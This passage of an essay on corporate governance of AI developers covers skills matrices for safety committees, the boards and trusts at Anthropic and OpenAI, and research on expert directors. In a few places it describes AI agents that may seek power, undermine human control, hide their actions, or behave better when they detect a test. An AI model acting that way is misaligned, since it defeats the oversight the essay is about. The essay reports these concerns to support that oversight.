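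Next, the members propose their own scores, with evidence for each, and somebody else checks them, because directors tend to think well of their own boards. In 2016 the Rock Center for Corporate Governance at Stanford University and The Miles Group, an advisory firm, surveyed 187 directors of American companies, and 89 per cent said their board had the skills and experience to oversee the company. Many may have been right, but the survey recorded only what they believed.

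One remedy is to have directors assess one another. VUCA, an Australian consultancy, recommends this for skills without a formal qualification, such as strategy and risk, because colleagues have seen what each person contributes. Peer assessment works poorly for machine learning on a committee of lay directors, because they can report that a colleague asks confident questions about a model but cannot tell whether those were the right questions. The committee needs a specialist from outside the company to score its members' machine learning skills.

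### A constructed example

The following committee is invented. Its four members have scored themselves honestly on five skills.

| Member | Machine learning | Test design and statistics | Security | Running a hazardous operation | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former chemical-plant manager | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Epidemiologist who led outbreak responses | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
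| Former security chief of an electricity grid | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Retired judge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Column average | 0 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| Highest score | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

This is an impressive group, but nobody on the committee has ever trained or tested a model. Its overall average of 1.7 out of 3 would still look respectable in a report to the full board, because four of the five columns average 2 or more and the high scores in law and security offset the zeros. A third member with a legal background does not help the committee judge whether testers brought out everything a model can do.

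The members should therefore look at the highest score in each column before any average. A sensible rule is to require at least one 3 in every column and, in columns that matter for release decisions, a second member at 2 or above in case the first is absent or mistaken.

Now suppose that each member adds one point under machine learning. The judge has been using a chatbot to summarise papers, the plant manager attended a two-day course, and the other two feel they have learned a good deal from briefings. The column now reads 1, 1, 1, 1, and the overall average rises to 1.9. If the company publishes a table with ticks, as many do, and gives a tick for any score above zero, the machine-learning column goes from no ticks to four. The table no longer shows the gap, even though the committee knows no more than before and each member exaggerated by only one point.

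Relying on averages can also lead the committee to choose the wrong recruit. Suppose it considers a machine-learning researcher who scores 3 in machine learning, 3 in test design, 1 in security and 0 in the other two columns. Appointing her would fill the only empty column but lower the overall average from 1.7 to 1.64, because she knows little about law or factories. Appointing a second plant manager with the same scores as the first would raise the average to 1.72.

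### Writing the brief and testing candidates

The recruitment brief should describe the expertise the committee lacks. For the invented committee, it would describe someone who has designed or led tests of large AI models for dangerous abilities and can explain a result to people outside the field. It would also state how many days the work takes, including the busy weeks before a major release, and which financial interests would rule a candidate out. The brief should also state what experience the committee does not need. Briefs often require previous experience on the board of a listed company, which would exclude most researchers and bring in more former chief executives.

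The committee can then test candidates on the actual work, for example by giving each of them half an hour to read a short evaluation report with a weakness in it. Suppose the report concludes that a model can't do a dangerous task because it failed all ten attempts. A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A good candidate would notice that ten attempts are too few and ask what help the testers gave the model.

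Lay members cannot reliably assess a candidate's technical answers, so they need an outside specialist at the interview. They can judge for themselves whether the candidate explained the problem clearly to them, and such explaining will be a large part of the job.

In large companies with many small stockholders, the sitting directors in effect choose their own colleagues, as Voogt and Verreynne (2018) point out in *Director Appointments*. They propose that boards work through a numbered checklist and publish it as evidence that they chose directors with the care the law expects. They based the checklist on skills matrices that large Australian companies had already disclosed. It therefore reflects actual practice, but it is less useful for AI developers, because few of those companies would have had any reason in 2018 to list the testing of AI models as a skill.

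At most listed companies, a nominating committee of independent directors runs the search for new directors. Anthropic is an exception, as Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She also chairs the board, according to Financial Express.

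One of the managers under oversight can therefore help decide what kind of director the company looks for, although her influence is limited because the trust chooses its own appointees. Consulting her also has some merit, since managers at an AI developer can tell a real machine-learning expert from someone who only sounds like one, which most lay directors can't do. The committee could ask for her advice without giving her a vote.

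### What the scores leave out

Someone can score 3 in every column and still be a poor overseer. AICD's article on boardroom behaviour criticises published skills matrices for not showing whether directors can apply their skills or are capable of "contrarian thinking". A safety committee most needs that capacity when managers are keen to release a model and everyone else in the meeting has agreed. The best evidence of it is a candidate's past conduct. Referees can describe a time when the candidate opposed a chief executive or a popular decision, and what happened to them as a result.

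Independence is also hard to score because it can change quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026. Its trustees are meant to be independent of the company's managers. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee. Still, a trustee or director who may later want a job from the managers has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and a skills matrix would not record this. A board could ask new members to agree not to take a job at the company for a year or two after they leave.

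The candidates who score highest on machine learning often have the closest ties to the industry. Because few organisations train the most capable models, many of the researchers who have tested these models have worked for one of the developers. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI before he joined its safety committee. A board may have to accept a director's past ties to a developer to get knowledge it cannot find elsewhere, and rely on its other members for independence.

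Boards tend to leave candidates' available time out of the skills matrix, even though it is easier to check than independence. Candidates can list all their other posts and the days each one takes. If a full-time chief executive offers two days a month, the committee in effect gets only a fraction of that person's expertise.

A column headed "AI" or "technology" also mixes two kinds of knowledge. An executive who introduced AI across a bank has learned about suppliers, costs, staff training and customer complaints. Judging whether a new model is safe requires different knowledge, such as how testers bring out a hidden ability, or whether a model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The executive would deserve a 3 for the first kind of knowledge and perhaps a 0 for the second. With a single column, the board would record a 3 and stop looking for a member who can judge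 safety.

### How accurate published matrices are

*The Changing Landscape of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, by Becher and his co-authors, is the main study of published matrices. It found that on average the tables seem to inform investors. Directors at companies that publish one receive more votes, especially directors whose contribution had been unclear. But it also found that companies were more likely to use a matrix for "window dressing", making their directors look more skilled than they are, after the company had performed poorly. Investors who paid less attention were less likely to notice.

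The researchers also compared the skills listed in a random sample of matrices with each director's full biography. Even counting related terms as matches, they found only 62 per cent of the average director's listed skills in the biography. They found none for 8 per cent of directors, and they matched the skills of every director at only 7 per cent of companies.

A skill that the matrix lists but the director's biography omits may still be real. Biographies are short, and a director may have learned about security in a job that the biography barely describes. The researchers found that matrices helped most where they added information that the biographies lacked. Their comparison shows how often an outsider has to take the company's word for a skill, which is most of what a reader needs to know before relying on a matrix. It doesn't show how often the company is wrong, because nobody tested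 the directors.

Published tables also tend to have the most marks for skills that are already common on boards. Equilar's *Hundreds of companies disclose board skills matrices* counted 2,788 board seats at American companies in 2017 and found that companies had marked 75 per cent of them for finance experience. Equifax, which keeps credit records on consumers, had marked all eleven of its directors for it. Less than two months after Equifax filed that table, hackers broke into its systems and went on to steal the personal data of about 147 million people. The table did not cause the breach, but its eleven marks for finance did not show investors which directors could question the company's security.

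### The reasons given for Anthropic's appointments

Anthropic announced five appointments in 2026 that bear on safety oversight. Two were directors, who now make up its safety and risk committee, and three were trustees. Each announcement gave reasons, but these are weak evidence of how the company and the trust chose, because announcements are partly public relations and may leave out what mattered most in private. The reasons do show which qualities both wanted the public to associate with the role.

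| Person | Seat | Main reasons given | Skills from the example that the reasons support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | Board; safety and risk committee | Senior posts in finance and the White House; experience of governance | None directly |
| Vas Narasimhan | Board; safety and risk committee | More than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry | Running a hazardous operation; test design and statistics |
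| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trust, January to August 2026 | Law, government and international affairs | Law |
| Ben Bernanke | Trust, from July 2026 | Economics; leadership in the 2008 financial crisis | Running a hazardous operation, by analogy |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trust, from October 2026 | Following evidence against received opinion; leading large scientific projects | Test design and statistics |

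Liddell's case shows how a director can suit a board but be a weak choice for one of its committees. Anthropic (2026) said he had spent his career "at the intersection of technology, public service, and governance", and did not mention AI safety. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) introduced him as a finance executive who had played a key part in taking General Motors public. Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for a stock-market listing four months later. A matrix for the whole board would probably have shown a need for someone like him. But boards fill their committees from the directors they already have, so a board that never lists the safety committee's decisions separately may staff it with people recruited for other work.

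Narasimhan fits better. Daniela Amodei said he had spent years doing what Anthropic thinks about every day, "getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale". His experience of drug trials should help him notice when a hopeful team reads too much into a good result. The comparison with AI is limited, because AI developers' tests are much newer than drug trials, which measure a fixed substance against an outcome that doctors agreed in advance. AI developers also usually decide for themselves whether to release a product, whereas an outside regulator decides whether a company may sell the drug. Shah, the trust's chair, gave a broader reason in Anthropic's announcement, saying that the trust's role is to appoint directors who will balance the company's duties to stockholders with its public mission.

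Judging by those announcements, the committee's two members arguably cover three of the five columns, if Liddell's governance experience counts towards law. The machine learning and security columns are empty. A third member could fill one of them, and a machine learning researcher who had also worked on security could fill both.

The trustees have a different job, since they choose directors and advise the company but don't approve releases. The announcements of their appointments emphasized model safety even less. Shah said Cuéllar would help Anthropic at a time when AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Anthropic (2026) did note that he had some relevant experience from co-leading California's working group on the most advanced AI models. When Anthropic announced Bernanke, it said he would lend his insight to its research on how AI changes the economy.

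The reasons for choosing Stubbs come closest to what a safety committee needs. He was on a team that found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which few physicists had expected. Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Kahn adds that Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI when a model gives different answers to the same question. People who test models for dangerous abilities face the same difficulty. Among the reasons given for the five, his were the most concrete evidence of a willingness to dissent, although disagreeing with other physicists is different from disagreeing with the managers who welcomed you.

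### The argument over breadth

Anthropic defended this mix of trustees when Richard Fontaine joined the trust, saying that advanced AI would reshape society "from global health to international security to the basic functioning of democratic institutions" and that the trust's membership reflected this. On this view, a group made up only of machine-learning researchers would miss many of the ways AI could do harm. The trust has taken the same approach to the board, choosing Reed Hastings for his leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's "societal challenges", as Shah put it in TheWrap's *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board of Directors*.

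Another argument for breadth, which Anthropic did not make, concerns the trustees' independence from the founders. The trustees' hardest decision would be to choose directors prepared to dismiss a chief executive, and a safety researcher who has known the company's founders for years might find that harder than a former central banker would.

Anthropic's own descriptions of the trustees strengthen Mowshowitz's criticism that the trust resembles a good-governance body more than a safety body. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, called the trustees "a group of experts in AI and ethics". The 2026 prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' four fields, which can serve as the columns of a skills matrix for the current trustees. Fontaine and, to a lesser extent, Stubbs cover national security, Bernanke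 and Fontaine cover public policy, and Shah covers social enterprise, but none of the trustees has made a career in AI safety.

How much the lack of a safety specialist matters depends partly on the trust's power. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. NPR reports that all seven co-founders, with a majority of the voting stockholders, could dissolve the trust. Stavros Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders had been aligned when Anthropic held back Mythos, so that episode does not show how the trustees would judge a release if the founders wanted to go ahead. The lack of a specialist may therefore matter little at first and more later. Several founders are AI researchers, so as they leave, the company's leadership will lose some of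 its technical knowledge while the trust gains influence.

Breadth is a good reason to have an economist and a national-security expert among five trustees, but it doesn't explain why none should be an AI safety specialist. One seat is vacant, so the trust can add a specialist without losing breadth. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. If they used the prospectus's list as their matrix, they would include AI safety experience in the brief for that seat, and they would need someone from outside Anthropic to help them judge the candidates.

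## Whether a technical expert on the board improves oversight

A designated expert is a director the board appoints for technical knowledge its other members lack. A skills matrix can show that a safety committee has no such expert, but not whether appointing one would improve the committee's oversight. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether it would, and the available research comes from other industries.

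### The arguments on each side

The argument for having a technical expert on the board is that they can check the evidence behind the reports the committee receives. For example, a risk report may conclude that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. A director who has designed tests for this risk can read the logs, notice that the testers never gave the model the software a real attacker would use, and tell the committee before it votes. Lay directors would have to rely on someone else to notice, and that person may work for the managers who wrote the report.

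*Board Oversight of AI*, an April 2026 article by Gesser, Juergens and Regner on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, makes the case against appointing an AI expert to the board. The three are partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton and were writing for companies of every kind. They fear that other directors will defer too much to the expert, leaving fewer people to challenge management, and will over time have less reason to learn about AI themselves. They also point out that few people have both deep AI knowledge and the qualities a listed company needs in a director, and that many of those who do have investments in AI companies or business ties to suppliers. Appointing an AI expert could also lead investors to ask why the board has no expert on cybersecurity or political risk.

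They recommend that every director have a basic understanding of AI and that the board rely on managers and outside advisers for the rest. They base their claim about deference on how groups tend to behave and give no data for it. They write that very few companies depend on AI so fundamentally that they need an expert on the board. This implies that some do, and a company that sells AI models is the obvious example. They also concede that their objections should not deter a company from appointing a good candidate.

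They suggest that directors can instead rely on a chief technology officer for updates on AI and its risks, but this has a weakness at an AI developer. The officer is a fairly neutral guide at a bank that buys its AI from a supplier, whereas the equivalent person at Anthropic or OpenAI built the model and wants to release it. Lay directors without an expert colleague will still defer to someone, usually a manager.

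### Two American rules that point in different directions

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 407, a listed company must tell investors whether its audit committee has at least one "financial expert", and explain why if it does not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, defined the expert as someone who understands accounting principles and internal controls, and who has prepared, audited or analysed accounts about as complex as the company's, or actively supervised people who did. The supervision option allowed many former chief executives to qualify.

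The SEC also addressed the concern that the other members would stop reading. It said that naming an expert does not increase that director's legal liability or reduce anyone else's duties.

After the financial crisis, Congress went further with banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large ones to have a risk committee with at least one risk management expert, but it did not define who counted as an expert. Most of the banks it covered already had such a committee.

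In March 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose whether any director had expertise in cybersecurity, and describe that expertise. It dropped this requirement from the final rule in July 2023, after commenters persuaded it that managers design and run a company's defences, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee this work without specialist knowledge. Companies must instead describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what expertise the responsible managers have.

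Neither rule settles whether a board needs a technical expert to oversee model safety, which resembles accounting in one way and cybersecurity in another. Like an audit committee, a safety committee has to decide whether to accept the conclusions of a particular document, which favours having a member who can understand it. But accountants work to standards that took decades to agree, so the SEC could define what a financial expert must know. People who test AI models have no such standards yet. A rule that required an "AI safety expert" might therefore define the term loosely, and many boards might satisfy it by appointing former technology executives.

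### Outsiders and the cost of information

The four studies that bear most closely on the question cover ordinary companies, banks and hospitals. None of them measured expertise in AI.

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines what happens when a company adds outside directors of any kind. A simple comparison would mislead, because a company in trouble may appoint outsiders in response, making it seem that they caused the trouble. The study avoided this problem by using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. Companies that did not meet this requirement had to change their boards whether they were doing well or badly.

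An early draft of the study, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), covered 2,897 American companies between 1996 and 2005. To estimate how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, it used the number of stock analysts following the company, the size of the errors in their earnings forecasts, and how much their forecasts differed. One of the outcomes was Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of the assets in its accounts.

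On average, adding outside directors made no clear difference, but the effect depended on how easily they could get information about the company. Raising their share of the board by ten percentage points increased Tobin's Q by about 19 per cent over five years where information was easy to get, and reduced it by about 31 per cent where it was hard to get. The published version reports the same pattern.

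Of the four studies, this one is the most likely to have found a causal effect, but it assumes that breaking the new rule in 2000 affected a company's later results only through its board. The direction of the effect reported in the draft is more credible than its size. The average board had ten members, so ten percentage points is one seat, and it is hard to believe that one outsider could lower a company's Q by nearly a third.

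The study measured a financial outcome and did not examine accidents, but its explanation also applies to safety committees. Outside directors who can't find out what is going on may push a company the wrong way. A lay safety committee could do this by approving a dangerous model, or by holding back a harmless one while a real danger goes unexamined. A designated expert should make information easier for the whole committee to obtain, but so would clearer reports from management, and Duchin and colleagues did not compare the two. Analysts' forecasts also don't show how hard a product is to understand, since analysts could predict an AI developer's revenue accurately without knowing whether its models are safe.

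### Doctors on hospital boards

The most encouraging evidence that experts help comes from English hospitals. In *Clinicians on the board*, Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013) collected the professional backgrounds of board members at hospital trusts, the public bodies that run one or more hospitals, between 2006 and 2009. Across 240 observations, each covering one trust in one year, they compared these backgrounds with the quality rating that a regulator, the Healthcare Commission, gave each trust, from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent).

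Trusts with more doctors on the board tended to have better ratings. The researchers' model predicted that a typical trust's chance of the top rating would rise from 22.8 to 30.2 per cent if doctors' share of the board rose from 8.3 to 18.2 per cent. That is roughly the change from one doctor among twelve members to two among eleven. Trusts with more doctors on the board also did better on death rates, after allowing for differences between the trusts. The researchers found no clear link between the ratings and how many board members were nurses or other health professionals.

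Good hospitals may find it easier to recruit doctors to their boards. Veronesi and colleagues tested for this by comparing each year's ratings with the previous year's boards, and the link remained. They also tried a statistical method that relied partly on the chief executive's professional background and assumed that this background affects quality only through the number of doctors on the board. That assumption is open to doubt, since a chief executive who is a doctor might improve a hospital in other ways. The result is still a correlation, though it is better supported than most.

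The measures had faults too. The ratings relied heavily on hospitals' self-assessments, and critics said hospitals inflated their scores. The death rates did not separate deaths that better care could have prevented from other deaths.

The larger difficulty in applying the study to a part-time committee is that most of the clinicians on the boards were full-time executives, including the medical director whom every trust had to have. They worked in the hospital every day and could persuade other doctors to accept a decision, which the researchers suggest may be one reason for the effect. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be a head of safety research with a seat on the board. The study therefore supports having technical knowledge in the boardroom, but it offers little evidence on whether a specialist who comes in a few days a month would improve oversight.

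A hospital board also gets constant feedback. The hospital treats thousands of patients a year, and if infections rise after a decision, the doctors on the board can trace the cause and correct it. An AI developer's safety committee may go years without seeing the harm it is meant to prevent, so its expert has far fewer chances to learn that a judgment was wrong.

The same three researchers, Kirkpatrick, Vallascas and Veronesi, also studied whether the type of expert matters. Their *Business Experts on Public Sector Boards* found that a larger share of business experts was associated with better financial management but had no effect on the quality of service. This suggests that directors improve what they know about, which would be a good reason to put a safety specialist on a safety committee. But their *Does clinical management improve efficiency?* found that trusts with more doctors on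 the board also managed their money better, a result the researchers advise readers to treat cautiously.

### Financial experts on bank boards

The strongest warning against assuming that expert directors improve oversight comes from banks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. After the crisis, many people blamed bank directors who did not understand what their banks were buying.

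The details come from an earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010). It covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. Financial experts made up 22 per cent of independent directors in 2003 and 27 per cent in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none. During 2007 and 2008 the average share price fell by 40 per cent. Share prices fell by about 5 per cent more at banks where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between banks.

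When the researchers accounted for each bank's loans, deposits and mortgage securities, the link disappeared for the full sample but remained for the larger banks. Among the larger banks, those with more experts had also entered the crisis with thinner capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks with a higher proportion of independent directors, expert or not, had less volatile share prices.

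This finding is also a correlation. Banks that wanted to take more risk may have sought out directors from finance, and the researchers acknowledge in their draft that the same banks might have done even worse without those experts. They found evidence against one explanation, that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything the executives proposed. They also note that another study, which measured expertise by directors' average years in banking, had very different results.

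Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, also found that among 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009, those with more financial expertise on the supervisory board took more risk and performed no better. They suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

How far the warning applies to AI depends on why the experts went with more risk. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) offered two possible reasons and tested neither:

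- Experts understood that shareholders keep the gains from a risky strategy while others bear part of the losses, and they owed their duty to shareholders.
- Experts were so familiar with complicated financial products that they were more willing to let the bank use them.

The first reason applies less to directors of a public benefit corporation, who may weigh the public's interest, and less still to OpenAI's committee, which belongs to a non-profit board. It applies more to an expert who holds shares in the company. The second reason could apply to any AI developer. Someone who has worked with language models for ten years has seen many alarming predictions fail, and may find a new model's odd behaviour less worrying than a newcomer would. The newcomer may be wrong, but a committee made up entirely of people from the field would miss that reaction.

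The draft also defined experts very broadly, including accountants at manufacturers and professors of business. Only 12 per cent of the experts were commercial bankers, and about a third held finance posts outside the financial industry. Many of them may have understood mortgage securities no better than the other directors did. This makes the study a weak test of whether directors who understand the evidence improve oversight. It is a better test of what happens when a board counts general experience of finance as expertise. A board whose skills matrix has a single column for AI can likewise count general experience of AI as expertise.

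This is the only one of the four studies that followed boards into a rare disaster, so its outcome is the closest to a safety committee's concerns. But it covers only one disaster, which hit all the banks at once, and it measures shareholders' losses through share prices, which don't reflect the harm to people who lost their homes or jobs.

The draft also cites an earlier finding that boards with more financial expertise had to correct their published accounts less often, which favours experts. Catching errors in a report is closer to what a safety committee wants from a specialist than setting a bank's appetite for risk is. However, an expert who is good at finding mistakes could still be too willing to accept risk.

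Another approach is to change what the board does, whoever sits on it. *Risk governance* studied American bank holding companies whose boards had adopted risk-appetite practices, meaning that they set a limit on the risk the bank would accept and checked whether it stayed within that limit. These banks performed better and had less risk of extreme losses. Capability thresholds serve a similar purpose at an AI developer, and lay directors can insist that managers respect a threshold even if the directors could not have set it themselves. Someone still has to judge whether the tests show that a model has crossed the threshold.

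### Whether the other members understand the expert

An expert's knowledge helps a committee only if the other members can use it. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director Skill Sets*, studied how directors' skills combine. They took the reasons that 1,031 American companies gave for nominating their directors between 2010 and 2013, and used a computer program to sort them into 20 skills, such as law, marketing and risk management. The average outside director had about three of these skills. Every board had someone with finance and accounting skills, as one would expect after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only 28 per cent had someone skilled in risk management, and fewer than 10 per cent had a scientist.

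The boards differed mainly in how varied their directors' skills were. Companies with more varied boards did not have a higher Tobin's Q, and companies performed better when their directors' skills overlapped. Adams and colleagues think this is because overlap gives directors common ground. Without it, a chief executive and a lawyer may each know something the other needs but struggle to use it because they approach problems so differently. *Do Opposites Attract?* (Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja, 2012) also found that wide differences in directors' expertise and incentives were associated with worse results for shareholders.

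These are correlations between skills that companies claimed and their stock market value. The sample left out banks and other financial companies, and market value is a poor measure of safety. Friction between directors can lower a company's value by slowing its investments, but the public may want a director on a safety committee who slows decisions by refusing to accept the common view.

In practice, an expert needs some common ground with the other directors. If a committee adds one machine-learning researcher to a retired general, a lawyer and a doctor, and nobody else learns enough to follow her, she will know that a test is weak but fail to convince them, because they will have no way to choose between her account and the managers'. Gesser and colleagues are right that all directors need basic knowledge of AI, but this is a reason to teach the other members, especially on a committee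 that has an expert.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained its second machine-learning specialist in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined Zico Kolter. In a statement published at the time, Christiano wrote that he hoped to "help provide expertise and assistance in a critical moment" and that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

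He was more definite about the industry. He does not think that AI developers, OpenAI included, are on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave two reasons for concern:

- AI systems may soon do AI research without human help. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could speed up progress very sharply. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
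- Developers train AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, to earn as much reward as they can. An agent could learn from this to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done. He believes recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

He wrote that developers can respond by improving their safeguards, slowing down where necessary, and sharing evidence about the risk and how well their safeguards work.

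A lay director would be unlikely to think of these questions unprompted. Most release decisions depend on whether a criminal could misuse a model, so managers focus their reports on that risk. A member who asks at every meeting how much of the company's research the models now do by themselves will change what managers report to the committee.

Christiano also fits poorly with the theory that familiarity makes experts relaxed, since he spent years at OpenAI and is more worried than most people in the field. But because he has published his views, managers who disagree with him can dismiss an objection as the one he was always going to make, and a lay colleague can't easily tell whether he is objecting to a particular model or to the whole direction of the industry. His colleagues should ask him in advance what evidence would persuade him that a particular model was safe enough to release,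 because his answer would make his later objections much harder to dismiss.

The conflicts of interest that Gesser and colleagues describe are likely to arise with any specialist as experienced as Christiano. His statement does not mention recusal, which is when a director takes no part in a decision because of a conflict. The committee might have to judge an evaluation by an organisation he founded, or a safeguard that depends on methods he helped to invent. Such ties do not always require a director to leave the room, and excluding the person who understands a method best could harm the decision. The committee can decide beforehand which ties he only has to declare and which stop him from voting.

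Recusals are also a reason to have two experts. If Christiano recused himself, Kolter could still question the researchers. A committee whose only expert was recused would again rely on managers until the conflict of interest ended, possibly during its hardest decision.

### How much deference costs

How much harm deference does depends on the kind of mistake the committee faces, although Gesser and his colleagues treat it as a general harm. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the kind of mistake matters.

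Suppose that a risk report contains one serious flaw, and that the committee will catch it if any of its five members does. Some flaws are plain to a careful reader. The report might describe tests on an earlier version of the model, or leave out a warning that a tester gave in writing. Let each member who reads the report, expert or not, have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a plain flaw. Other flaws are technical, such as a test that fails to bring out what the model can do. Let a lay member have a 2 per cent chance of noticing a technical flaw, and an expert 70 per cent. If the members read independently, the committee's chances are as follows:

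| Committee | Plain flaw | Technical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Five lay members, all reading | 67% | 10% |
| One expert and four lay members, all reading | 67% | 72% |
| One expert reading, four lay members deferring | 20% | 70% |

For example, if five readers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a plain flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

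An expert makes the committee far more likely to catch technical flaws, almost regardless of whether the other members defer. But the expert is no better than another careful reader at catching plain flaws, so a committee that leaves the reading to the expert catches far fewer of them than a committee without one. The numbers are made up, and real directors discuss what they read, so their chances of catching a flaw are not independent. The pattern still holds as long as experts have a large advantage on technical points and little or none elsewhere.

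Lay members therefore lose little by relying on an expert colleague's view of a test's design, provided they still read the whole report. They should also judge for themselves how much risk the public ought to bear. The danger is that they start deferring to the expert on everything else, because the expert answers other questions as fluently as technical ones.

A second expert raises the chance of catching a technical flaw to 91 per cent in this example, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. Researchers who trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers will tend to miss the same things. Two experts who disagree in front of the lay members may do more good than two who agree, because the lay members learn that the field has not settled the point and have a reason to ask about it.

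Kolter, one of the experts on OpenAI's committee, also chairs it, so the other members may defer to his position as well as his knowledge. He could counter this by asking Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone for their views on a report before he or Christiano speaks.

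## Induction into a technical field

Lay members like Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone must be able to follow a safety report to give a useful view of it before the specialists speak. Induction, a programme of reading, teaching, meetings and visits for new directors, should teach a lawyer or a general to do this within a few months.

Induction can teach part-time directors the field's vocabulary, how its tests work and go wrong, and which specialists disagree and about what, though it can't make them researchers.

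### What a newcomer can learn by talking

In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, use the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk competently with specialists without being able to do their work. They think people can acquire it by talking with specialists for long enough. Managers of technical projects rely on it, as do members of research grant committees, who judge experiments they could not carry out.

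The main test used by Collins, Evans and colleagues is the imitation game. A judge questions someone who has a certain experience and someone pretending to have it, and tries to tell from their answers who is pretending. Their 2006 paper, *Experiments with interactional expertise*, found that pretenders passed if they had spent long enough among the people they were imitating. Colour-blind people, who grow up hearing others talk about colour, could pass as people who see it, but people without perfect pitch gave themselves away because they had seldom heard anyone discuss having it.

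Collins also took the test himself, after spending years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. According to UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), he and a physicist in the field answered seven questions set by an expert, and nine researchers tried to pick out the physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a harder test ten years later, with eight questions. His marks were close to those of the gravitational-wave physicists and well above those of other physicists and of sociologists.

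These results suggest that an outsider can learn a lot about a technical field through conversation. But they come from the people who proposed the idea, and the most striking ones concern one man, Collins. In the first physics test, the organisers barred mathematical questions and edited out clues in the writing style. By then Collins had also spent nearly a decade in close contact with the physicists, far more than any new director will get.

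An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish shows the skill in use. Barish directed LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Collins, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, argued that the team first needed more research on noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that the greater length of the new detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration planned for the large detectors. It had not. Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, but he expected that engineers could remove it with hard work.

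A director with some of this skill would ask whether the testers gave a model the same tools and settings that customers will have. To ask this, the director needs to know that settings affect the result, but doesn't need to be able to build a test.

Collins did not claim a say in how to build LIGO, because Barish had to take responsibility for the scientific judgment. A director does have a vote, but can still use Collins and Evans's distinction between the technical part of a public decision and the political part, where outsiders' views of the public interest belong. They add that specialists may need to present the same uncertainty differently when lives are at stake. A doubt too small to justify another physics experiment could still justify caution if being wrong might cause cancer. A lay director who understands how uncertain a test result is can ask the researchers to describe that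 uncertainty with the possible harm in mind.

Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make people think they understand a subject when they don't. In notes on his argument with Barish, Collins stopped the transcript before his own reply and invited readers to work out what he should say next. Those who couldn't do so had learned less than they thought. The same test works in an induction. A director who can repeat an explanation may only have remembered it, so a better check is to present a new claim and have the director say what they would ask next.

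Reading alone doesn't teach a director which claims specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves that he claimed to have detected years earlier. Specialists ignored it, but an outsider could learn that only by talking to them. Much AI research appears online before peer review, so a director who only reads would often have the same difficulty.

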